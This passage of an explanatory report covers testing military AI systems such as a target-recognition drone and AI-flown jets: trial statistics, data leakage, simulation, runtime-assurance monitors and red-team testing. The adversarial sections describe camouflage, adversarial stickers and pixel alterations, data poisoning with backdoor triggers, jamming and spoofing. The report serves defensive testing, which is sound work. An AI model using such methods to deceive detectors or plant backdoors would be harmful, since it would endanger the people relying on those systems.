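| It marks at least 95 per cent of armoured vehicles | Flights over all twelve types on a test range | The range vehicles look like the enemy's | Enemy crews have welded metal screens onto their tanks |
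| Analysts notice when it leaves its envelope | Trials in failing light and heavy rain | Ordinary analysts took part, with a normal workload | In combat they receive dozens of other warnings |
| Units fly the version that testers tried | Software records | Nobody has changed the model since | The supplier retrained it last month |

The Department of Defense calls the entries in the last column "defeaters" and asks testers to write down and answer each one. This is probably the most valuable part of the exercise, since the people who assemble the case usually want the system to pass.

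Richard and colleagues offer a way to search for defeaters. Any test uses a particular version of the system, under certain conditions, at certain sampled points, with certain measures, and the argument can fail at any of these. After the tests, engineers may have compressed the drone's model to fit a smaller computer. The lorries on the range may all have been empty. Testers may have sampled "daylight" only between ten and four, when the range was open. They may have counted video frames when the brigade cares about vehicles. In each case, the test results could be correct and still not support the claim.

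The Department of Defense acknowledges that assurance cases take time and money, become intricate for complex systems, and do not easily yield an overall level of confidence. Officials who want a single score won't get one, but they can see which step of the argument to question.

### Three thousand clean trials

The first row of the table relies on 3,000 vehicles and no false alarms. The number comes from a short calculation.

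Suppose the drone's true false-alarm rate is p. It handles one unarmoured vehicle correctly with probability 1 − p, and n of them in a row, if the trials are independent, with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen a clean run want to know how high p could be before such a run became implausible. By convention they draw the line at a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

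p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure (exactly 2,995). A claim of one in 100 needs about 300, and a claim of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000. The 95 per cent means that if the system's true failure rate were above the claimed limit, a run of this length with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

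This rule can fail a good system. A drone with a true false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is ten times better than the army requires, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 3,000 trials and failing. Testers can cut that risk to about 8 per cent by allowing one false alarm in a longer run of about 4,750 trials. But they must fix the length of the run beforehand, because extending the test each time the drone fails would give a bad drone repeated chances to pass by luck.

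Testers can easily find 3,000 civilian vehicles on any busy road, but armoured vehicles of the enemy's types are much scarcer. The drone's recall claim is looser, so it needs fewer trials, but testers would still want 59 armoured vehicles in a row without a miss, or a longer run if they allow some misses. Testing a claim about a missile with 3,000 live firings would be impractical, because each trial destroys the missile.

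The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If 150 of the 3,000 vehicles appeared in rain, a brigade attacking in rain could rely on only those 150 trials. With no failures among them, they support a limit of 3/150, or one in 50. The drone's failure rate in rain could be 20 times the required limit, and the overall result would barely show it.

### A million combinations and 28 flights

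Testing every combination of conditions to settle this would take too many trials. Suppose ten conditions affect the drone: light, rain, background, height, camera angle, vehicle type, vehicle speed, netting, nearby traffic and dust. If testers divide each into four levels, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Running one trial of each would take about two years at one trial a minute, around the clock. Getting 3,000 clean trials of each would require more than three billion trials.

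Ten conditions is also a short list. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces.

Testers cannot cover every combination of all ten conditions, so in combinatorial testing they make sure that every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of every other condition. For example, rain must appear with dusk in at least one trial, dusk with netting in at least one, and netting with rain in at least one.

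The saving is large because each flight covers many pairs at once. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 720. Each flight sets every condition to one level, so it covers 45 of the 720. At least 16 flights are therefore needed, and 28 are enough. A standard design covers every pair among five four-level conditions in 16 flights. Testers can extend this design to ten conditions by giving the sixth condition the same level as the first, the seventh the same as the second, and so on. This misses only the combinations in which a condition and its partner have different levels, and 12 more flights cover those.

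*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that combinatorial testing can greatly reduce the number of test cases without losing its ability to find defects. It works well when one or two conditions are enough to trigger a fault. For example, if a drone confuses lorries with tanks whenever it is dusty, 28 flights will probably reveal the fault.

But some faults appear only when three conditions occur together. The system might mistake a lorry for a tank only when the sun is low, the road is dusty and the drone sees the lorry from the side. The ten conditions have 7,680 three-way combinations, and 28 flights can cover at most 3,360 of them, or 44 per cent. Testers can design a larger set of flights to cover every three-way combination, but that set could still miss faults that need four conditions.

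Tests can also miss faults that lie between the chosen levels. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must first reduce any continuous condition to a finite set of values. If they test height at 200, 330, 460 and 600 metres, they may miss that the drone fails at 400. The Department of Defense warns that standard test designs, including combinatorial ones, may not capture the range of a learned model's behaviour. It recommends adding searches in which testers use each result to choose the next test, so that if they find a weakness at 400 metres, they test nearby heights.

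Twenty-eight flights without a fault also do not establish an error rate. The design deliberately tests rare combinations of conditions as much as common ones, so its results do not represent a normal week. The army needs both a designed set of tests, to look for faults with few flights, and a large random sample of expected conditions, to estimate how often the drone is wrong.

### When 3,000 trials are worth 144

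The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but trials of a camera are rarely independent. Thirty frames of the same lorry are hardly more informative than one. Even different lorries on one flight share the same light, road, height and lens.

Suppose the 3,000 vehicles came from 30 flights, with 100 vehicles on each. Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster. ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 20.8, and the 3,000 vehicles provide about as much evidence as 144 independent ones. The upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 50.

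Richard and colleagues note that correlated errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is, even when the estimate is usable. This is awkward to correct after a run with no failures, because testers cannot work out how failures cluster and have to assume a value of ρ and defend it. Flying 300 short sorties on different days would be better than flying 30 long ones and arguing over the assumed ρ.

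Software updates cause a different problem, because the 3,000 trials tested only the version that flew them. If the supplier retrains the model, the new version may do better on average but worse on one type of lorry, and strictly speaking its trial count starts at zero. Testers can rerun old footage cheaply, but developers become familiar with footage that is used repeatedly, which is one reason for the rules on test data.

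The Department of Defense recommends isolating critical code from the rest of the software, so that a change to a map display does not require new tests of the flight controls. Isolation can also protect the drone's recognition model from changes elsewhere, but it does not help much when the model itself is retrained, because retraining can alter parameters throughout the model.

American programme managers have to decide in advance which changes call for a new evaluation, but they get limited help. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They found that direction was weak or missing on what should trigger retraining and how to manage a decline in performance, although supplementary guidance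 filled some of the gaps.

Evidence can become outdated even if the system hasn't been updated, for example when traffic changes as refugees leave or the enemy brings in a new vehicle. Richard and colleagues propose stating the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for what remains uncertain. For the drone, the evidence might expire after retraining, a change of camera or the first sighting of an unlisted vehicle.

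The hardest gap to deal with is a condition that nobody listed. Suppose smoke from burning fields covers 2 per cent of the vehicles the drone sees, and in smoke it gives a false alarm half the time. Even if it gives no false alarms otherwise, its overall rate is one in 100, ten times the limit. The 3,000 trials without a false alarm would be accurate for the listed conditions, but they would not reveal the problem because none of them included smoke. More trials under those conditions would not reveal it either. An enemy who discovered the weakness could light more fires to cause more false alarms.

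### People and ordinary weapons

This standard can seem unfair because armies already accept people and ordinary weapons on incomplete evidence. They buy artillery shells without testing them at every range, in every wind and at every temperature, and they do not ask a new analyst to classify 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. By this argument, they should accept the drone on incomplete evidence too.

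The objection is correct that exhaustive testing has never been the standard, and it is a useful check on officials who demand near-perfection from a machine without measuring the people it would assist. But it holds only if a gap in the evidence means the same thing in each case.

Testers can use physics to predict much of how a shell will perform in conditions they haven't tried. The Department of Defense explains that the behaviour of physical systems generally changes smoothly and fairly slowly within their performance envelope. If a gun shoots accurately at 10 and 12 kilometres, testers have good reason to expect it to do so at 11. Engineers tend to know where the exceptions are. Aircraft and shells, for example, behave erratically near the speed of sound, so testers concentrate their trials there.

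For many learned models, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly, as physics does for objects near the speed of sound. Because these models are sensitive to small changes in input, their failures may be scattered across the range of operating conditions instead of concentrated at its extremes. Good results at 330 and 460 metres are therefore weaker evidence of how the drone's recognition model will perform at 400 metres than similar results would be for a gun. The Department of Defense warns that test designs that interpolate between tested points tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are, so it wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

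This difference is one of degree. Conventional software can also fail abruptly, and armed forces have fielded plenty of it. Physical weapons can fail unexpectedly too, as the M16 did in Vietnam. And a learned model's behavior may change smoothly as some conditions vary, which testers can check by taking closely spaced measurements. The reply to the objection justifies asking for more evidence between the tested points, but not for evidence at every point between them.

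People are harder to compare, because their performance does not vary smoothly with conditions and tired analysts make bad mistakes. But an examiner who has watched an analyst identify tanks in rain and at dusk can reasonably expect some competence in rain at dusk, because generations of instructors have seen how people transfer skills. Instructors have much less experience of how a new model transfers them.

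The comparison with people suggests a practical way to field the drone. Armies qualify recruits for simple tasks first, and the Department of Defense proposes certifying autonomous systems the same way, task by task. The army could clear the drone for open farmland in daylight, where it has the most trials, and add villages and dusk as evidence accumulates.

It could also add runtime assurance, a simpler, checked monitor that takes over when the unproven algorithm leaves safe limits. The Department of Defense would accept weaker evidence about an algorithm with a validated monitor. On the drone, the monitor could switch off the alarms when the light or the height was outside the envelope. It would be much harder to build one that detected when the model had mistaken a combine harvester for a tank.

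## Test data, simulation and live trials

Much of the evidence about the drone's recognition model will probably come from stored images, which testers can use long before they fly the drone. But if developers have already used an image to build the model, a correct answer on that image is weak evidence of how the drone will perform over a new road.

### Four sets of images

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers therefore divides the data into four sets:

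| Data set | Use | Who holds it | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers adjust the model's parameters on these examples | Developers, with access for testers | The model fits examples it has already processed |
| Validation | Developers compare versions and choose settings for the learning process | Developers, with access for testers | The settings suit this kind of image |
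| Test | Both sides check the finished model | Developers and testers | The model handles new images of a familiar kind |
| Independent test | Testers judge performance for the mission | Testers only | The model copes with conditions its developers did not choose |

Even when testers have their own test set, the shared one helps both sides check that they are measuring the same thing. If the army gets a lower score than the developer on identical images, the fault is probably in the set-up, and the two sides can look for the cause without exposing the withheld images.

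Testers build the independent set around existing war-planning scenarios and allow for erroneous inputs, such as a corrupted picture. A "trusted agent" appointed by the programme manager helps them keep the set from the developers. According to the manual, the set should also grow over time to cover more of the conditions in which units will use the system.

### How test images leak

Leakage happens when test images, or information about them, influence the model before the test. The manual prohibits the independent set from sharing any instance with the other three sets. This rules out identical images but not nearly identical ones, such as two video frames of the same lorry taken a thirtieth of a second apart.

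Suppose 400 of the 1,000 pictures in a test set come from flights that also supplied training pictures. The model classifies 99 per cent of those correctly, but only 70 per cent of the other 600, which come from new flights. Its overall score is about 82 per cent, which overstates how well it would do on new flights. Testers can prevent this by assigning all the pictures from a given flight, place or vehicle to the same set, instead of assigning pictures individually.

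A lower score on the independent images is the usual warning sign, but testers cannot identify the cause from the score alone because they choose some of those images to be harder. They can start with independent images taken in familiar conditions, such as new summer flights over farmland. If the score drops even there, probably either leakage inflated the earlier score or the developers tuned the model too closely to their own images. If it drops only in fog or over towns, the training images probably did not represent those conditions.

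Developers can also benefit from withheld images without seeing them, if testers keep telling them the scores. Suppose they submit 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and testers score them all on the same 400 images. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score almost 93 per cent on average, and an official who saw only that score would think the model had improved. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. Developers need to hear about faults to fix them, so testers have to report some results, but they can use fresh images for the final test.

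Under the manual, both the training set and the independent set may include synthetic images, and testers should record which images are real. But if the same software generated the snow in both sets, a good score may show only that the model recognises that software's snow.

The manual also suggests measuring how much the test set differs from the training set and checking whether the data include the combinations of features found in the field, much as combinatorial testing does for flight conditions.

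### Confident and wrong

A 2021 Air Force experiment shows how a model can fail when its training images show only one view of a target. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a target-recognition model trained on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When the model received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its reported confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, Defense One reported that year.

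Operators often use a model's reported confidence to decide which alarms to check. Raising the confidence threshold removes few false alarms if the model is as confident about its mistakes as about its correct detections. Testers should therefore compare reported confidence with actual accuracy for each viewing angle and type of weather.

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. These percentages do not cover false alarms.

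Both results are old and do not apply to the models that forces use in 2026. To address the underlying fault, a Pentagon manual that took effect in December 2024 requires test plans to explain how the training images relate to the test images, including where each came from and which operating conditions they cover.

### When a simulator supplies the examples

The four sets suit models that learn from labelled examples. They fit poorly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward for good results. The manual excludes both reinforcement learning and generative AI. Developers used reinforcement learning for the Pentagon's best-known experiments in automated dogfighting, or close-range air combat.

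A dogfighting program learns from fights in a simulator, so testers have no collection of photographs to split between training and testing. If the simulated aircraft turns more tightly than the real one, the program may learn manoeuvres that work only because of that error. Testing it in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, much as testing an image model on its training pictures would not show how well it handles new ones.

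Simulation is still indispensable. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that showing an autonomous control system to be safe by traditional methods might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. In a simulator, testers can repeat one encounter thousands of times while changing a single condition, or make an engine fail at low altitude without losing an aircraft. They learn how the program behaves in the simulated world and which cases justify an expensive live trial.

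Testers have to compare the simulator with real flights to find out whether it is accurate enough. They might start a real and a simulated aircraft at the same height and speed, give both the same commands and measure how far their paths diverge. Good agreement in gentle turns would not justify relying on the simulator for violent ones. Developers can also vary the simulated drag, thrust and sensor delays during training, so that the program does not depend on one exact set of values.

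Testers and contractors do not always have the simulation tools they need. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give them common, validated tools so that each project does not have to build its own. GAO found that policies for the Pentagon's main routes for buying weapons largely did not require several good practices, including giving testers access to digital twins, which are virtual models of a physical system.

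### Real aircraft, simulated opponents

Testers can make tests more realistic in stages by mixing live, virtual and constructive elements. In the test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, an autonomous aircraft had to join another in formation. The other aircraft could be a real one (live), a simulator on the ground with a person at the controls (virtual) or a computer program (constructive). With a virtual or constructive partner, the autonomous aircraft receives signals as if another aircraft were nearby, but the two cannot collide, and the army pays to fly only one aircraft.

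Flying a real aircraft against a simulated opponent can show whether the software runs fast enough on the aircraft's own computers and whether the airframe responds as expected. It is much less useful for testing sensors, because the simulation can give the software the opponent's exact position, whereas a real camera or radar may lose a target in cloud or pick up the wrong one.

Live trials test the real sensors, airframe and crew together in real weather, and can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. But they are slow and expensive, and safety rules prevent testers from recreating some of the conditions that matter most in war. A successful live trial shows only that the system worked on that day with that version of the software. Testers still need simulation and repeated trials to estimate how often it would work in other conditions.

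### From simulator to fighter jet

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School, shows how these methods can be used together. It was built to imitate other aircraft, and engineers can load experimental flight software onto it and still have a separate way to return control to a pilot.

The dogfighting programs began in simulation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, chose eight teams for its AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one of those teams, describes proposals ranging from written rules to systems that learned the whole task. The team's own program switched between several learned policies, each specialised for a different part of a fight. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the programs went undefeated in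 simulated fights against a military pilot.

A program could win in the simulator with a turn that would have broken a real jet. The simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so developers added structural limits before live flights began. Shield AI (2025), which supplied some of the software, describes a stage between simulation and flight in which engineers connected its programs to real aircraft hardware on the ground.

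The first flights on the X-62A, in December 2022, used a real aircraft but simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results, as it had expected. The jet later flew against crewed F-16s. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team built up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

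The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, although accounts differ on whether that total includes the dogfights. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to Breaking Defense, the team sometimes revised the flight software within a day, and engineers could load a new version after take-off.

Such rapid changes are useful for research but make it hard to combine the flights as evidence, because flights by one version don't count towards the record of the next. The trials are better evidence about the method, and about whether a team can safely fly unproven software in a crewed jet, than about the reliability of any one version. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme for DARPA, made a similar point, saying that asking who won the dogfights missed some of what the team had tested. The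 results remain classified.

### Why test pilots switched it off

Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the AI independently of its software. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said they had not had to take control from the AI in the earlier flights either.

*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a different account from Josh Wallin of CNAS. He said many of the novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation became "reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy" and end the test. Perhaps Hefron meant that no emergency had forced the pilots to act, while Wallin was including runs they stopped because they disliked what they saw. The public accounts don't settle whether this explanation is right, and Wallin was describing other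 people's trials.

Wallin did not describe the manoeuvres, but the problem could arise because a program can safely practise passing very close to an opponent in simulation, where a crash only ends the run. A pilot in the real jet has perhaps a second to decide whether a strange turn is a clever attack or a software fault. Switching the program off is the sensible choice, even if the turn would have been safe.

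When a pilot switches off the AI during a manoeuvre, nobody learns how the manoeuvre would have ended. If testers drop these interrupted runs from the results, the remaining ones will overrepresent behaviour that pilots find familiar. Testers should report the interrupted runs as a separate outcome and include the pilot's reason for each. They can then replay the moments before the switch-off in a simulator, though the result will be only as good as the simulator's model of the aircraft.

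CNAS recommends that operators work with developers from early on and that developers make novel tactics easier to explain. Developers could also reduce the reward for manoeuvres that pilots will not tolerate. This would make the program easier to test and to fly beside, but it might remove some of the unusual tactics that made it worth building.

### A monitor that can take control

The X-62A relies on both its pilots and runtime assurance, a monitor of the kind the army could put on its drone. Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways to build one. A switching monitor replaces the unproven program's command with a planned safety manoeuvre, while a filtering monitor changes the command only as much as necessary.

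Engineers confine each experiment to a smaller range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres than the F-16 can handle. If the aircraft reaches a boundary of that range, its "safety trips" turn off the experimental software and restore normal F-16 handling while the pilot still has room to recover. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), this allows a team to update a program and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness problems.

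Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler monitor that blends two commands. It repeatedly predicts where the aircraft would go if it began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, immediately. The monitor then uses a number, λ, between 0 and 1:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the predicted recovery stays well within the limits, λ is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over.

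Suppose an aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet, and pulling out of its present dive would take 2,000 feet. At 8,000 feet, the lowest point of the recovery would be 6,000, so the pilot still has some freedom. At 7,000 feet, the recovery would only just clear the limit, so the monitor must have full control by then. A monitor that checked only the current height against the limit would act too late.

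Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor that enforces flight limits on the X-62A, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits covered height, the force of turns and the boundary of a permitted area, sometimes in combination. The pilot deliberately tried to break them, and the monitor held every limit. This is good evidence that the method works on a full-size fighter, but a learned program could produce patterns of commands that the human pilot did not try.

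Like the drone's monitor, this one can't check whether the aircraft has found the right target. Its predictions also depend on an accurate model of the jet. If the model uses the wrong weight, for example, the monitor may underestimate the height needed for a recovery.

### Real sensors in 2026

The dogfights left several conditions of combat untested. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A did not yet integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat.

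The Air Force filled part of the first gap in April 2026. In a programme called HAVE HEAT, an AI agent flew the X-62A on 27 intercepts over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38, a crewed training jet. Earlier autonomy tests had relied more on simulated information about the target, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

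This is an advance because the agent had to act on what a sensor detected in the sky over California, but the sample is small. Even if the agent never failed, 27 independent intercepts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in ten, and intercepts on the same flight are not fully independent because they share much of the same weather. A T-38 on a test range is also a much easier target than an enemy using decoys and jamming.

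The Air Force is extending the work to aircraft closer to those in ordinary squadrons. Its VENOM programme has modified F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. Pilots began checking that the modified jets worked properly in June 2026, and an agent took control in flight about a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent.

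### Accidents with uncrewed craft

Combat drones have no safety pilot on board. The YFQ-42A, a prototype of the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, first flew in August 2025. It crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026 and was destroyed, but nobody was injured. The manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). Flights had resumed by 21 May, after the company changed the software and reviewed the accident with the Air Force.

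The Navy had two accidents with drone boats off California in the summer of 2025. In the first, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but the captain was rescued. Weeks later, during a trial in July, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another struck its side and vaulted over the deck. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

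The reported faults lay in a basic calculation, in the connections between systems and in what people did around them. None involved a model mistaking one object for another, so a better score on withheld images would not have prevented the accidents. As with the Sergeant York, testers had to try the whole system, including the tow rope.

The towing accident also complicates a sensible proposal from CNAS that test safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when no crew is on board. Testers can risk losing an uncrewed boat in trials that would be too dangerous with sailors aboard, and they may learn faster as a result. But people still launch, tow and recover the boats, so safety rules have to protect those people.

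The Navy has kept expanding its use of drone boats. The type that capsized the support boat took part in its first live-fire training exercise in July 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). In September the Navy chose three companies to build 30 larger uncrewed vessels for about $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs*). A medium-sized uncrewed vessel went on its first deployment that autumn (Seck, 2026, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats*). These steps show growing confidence in the boats but do not establish how often the 2025 faults would recur.

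Manufacturers often say that accidents are a normal part of testing, and they have a point, since a programme that has none may be avoiding difficult trials. When Reuters documented failures in tests of drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, a company spokesperson called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. The company added that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters could not establish how many Altius test flights had failed. A buyer would need to know the number of failed flights, the conditions of each flight and the software version on board.

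## Testing against an enemy who adapts

Failure counts from a test range usually reflect conditions that nobody was trying to make worse. An enemy looks for the conditions in which a system fails and creates more of them.

Suppose the army's drone finds 95 per cent of armoured vehicles but never recognises one under a certain striped net. If one tank in 1,000 carries that net, the weakness lowers the drone's recall by about a tenth of a percentage point, and a test with 59 tanks has a 94 per cent chance of including none with the net. If the enemy learns of the weakness and puts the net on every tank, recall falls to zero. Snow might reduce recall just as much, but the drone's weakness won't make snow more frequent.

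Testers can therefore learn little about the worst case from average performance. They need adversarial testing, in which people play the enemy and try to deceive, jam or corrupt the system. The Department of Defense says its operational testers may evaluate how a model performs under such attacks, but they have little experience to draw on. DARPA's *SABER* outlines a programme to build a team that attacks American battlefield AI. According to the outline, much of the earlier work on robustness dealt with natural changes in data, and the security risks of these systems remain largely unknown.

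### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

DARPA invited US Marines to sneak up on a system designed to detect people. Paul Scharre of CNAS recounts the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. The developers trained the system on a squad of Marines who walked around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch it undetected would win. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

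Scharre heard the story in an interview with Phil Root, a DARPA official, and cautioned that it did not show what AI could do even in 2023. But it does show that a few failures can expose a serious weakness and refute a claim that would take thousands of failure-free trials to support. A system that caught a third of disguised Marines would miss eight in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent.

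Camouflage hides real targets, which lowers the recall of the army's drone. Decoys create false targets, which lower its precision and waste the analysts' time. Testers can imitate both with nets, paint, branches, dummy tanks and heaters that mimic a warm engine. They should also let some ordinary soldiers spend an afternoon inventing disguises from a pile of materials, since the Marines needed no knowledge of AI to invent theirs. A pass would show that the drone can handle these particular disguises at the distances and angles flown.

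Researchers also use detectors to design disguises. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns that make several detectors less likely to find the wearer from a drone. Unlike earlier patterns of this kind, which people could easily notice, these match their surroundings. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes changing a whole vehicle's appearance to deceive a detector without attracting human attention. Testers therefore cannot assume that an analyst will catch what the model misses, and should show the footage to both.

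### Altered images

An attacker who can reach the drone's video can alter it before the model receives it. If the attacker has a copy of the model, they can calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase the model's error, make those changes and repeat the process. A person may not see any difference between the altered video and the original.

An attacker without access to the video can change the scene instead. Matt Turek of DARPA said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a specially designed sticker could make a model overlook a tank or classify it as a school bus. Such a sticker is harder to design than a digital alteration because it has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light.

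Testers can try thousands of digital alterations on stored images overnight, but to test stickers they have to print them and fly the drone past them. Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, objects in his presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that most earlier academic work ignored attacks someone could carry out physically. A drone's model that withstands small changes spread across an image may still fail when a sticker completely changes one part of it.

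### Corrupted training data

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples or labels a model learns from. This may make the model worse in general, which ordinary tests can reveal. A subtler attack plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears. For example, it might recognise every tank except those with a certain symbol on the turret. Test images withheld from training would not expose this, because none would contain the symbol.

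An attacker may be able to poison training data without breaking into a database. Bastian's presentation includes manipulating the environment as one way to do this. If the army retrains its model on footage from the front, the enemy can influence that footage by choosing what to park in view of the drone.

Testers can plant known bad examples in a copy of the training data, then record whether the developers' checks catch them and how the retrained model behaves. The Department of Defense suggests using simulation to generate such examples. *AutoDetect* (2025) proposes using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, to detect data poisoning in military object recognition. If the checks catch everything the testers planted, they work against those kinds of poison, but the supplier's original data could still contain another kind.

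### Jamming and cyber attack

Jamming drowns out a radio signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Either could cut the drone off from its analysts or mislead it about its own position, so that it reports real tanks in the wrong place. The Department of Defense warns that a system with little human oversight may lack the "sanity check" an operator would make. Testers can jam or spoof the drone's signals on a test range and record whether it returns, stops reporting or keeps sending wrong positions. Passing shows only that the drone can handle the types and strengths of interference they used.

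A system that works without one signal still depends on others. Vehicles in DARPA's RACER programme drove themselves across rough ground without satellite navigation or pre-mapped routes, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). Jamming satellite signals should therefore affect them less, but an enemy could still try to deceive their cameras and laser sensors.

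An intruder in the drone's computers could corrupt its video, replace its model or copy the model to prepare other attacks. Bastian's presentation marks eight points where an enemy could attack a typical system, from the scene in front of the sensors to the data store and the software that runs the finished model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said security work had focused too much on the model alone.

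### Running an attack as a test

Before an adversarial test of the drone, the army has to decide what the attackers will know. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access. Broadly, white-box attackers have the model itself, grey-box attackers know part of how it works, black-box attackers can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and hidden-box attackers cannot do even that. The army should include a white-box test, because a drone that flies over contested ground will eventually crash there, and the enemy may recover its computer.

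The attackers also need limits on their time and resources. DARPA plans at least seven days for each experiment and sets no limit on computing power, but it records how much the attackers use. The army might give four people ten days, a drone to take apart and whatever materials a tank crew could carry.

Testers should define success before the test starts. For example, the attackers might win if a disguise that a crew can fit in an hour cuts the drone's recall below 50 per cent. The drone would fly past the same tanks with and without the disguise, in alternating passes. If it found 38 of 40 bare tanks but only 12 of 40 disguised ones, recall would have fallen from 95 to 30 per cent. Without the bare tanks, nobody could tell whether the disguise or something else, such as haze, had caused the misses. Testers should also record the attacks that failed and whether the analysts noticed the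 disguise.

Once the developers have a fix, testers repeat the successful attack and rerun ordinary trials, in case the fix has made the drone worse at something else. Then they give the attackers the new version and time to find a way round it. This last step is essential because the developers may only have taught the model to recognise one net. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences that their inventors had already evaluated, and circumvented them with attacks designed for each one.

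### What GARD and SABER have produced

In 2019 DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), its first large programme in this field. Defences at the time tended to work only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*. The programme sought defences against broad categories of attack.

GARD ended in 2024, and its main public products are tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox gives developers standard attacks and defences. Armory lets testers run repeatable trials of a defence, and researchers can use a set of images called APRICOT to study printed patches in real scenes. DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. Turek called the programme's defences state of the art, but gave no figures for how well they protect military systems in the field. The tools make it easy to check a model against known attacks, which is a sensible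 minimum.

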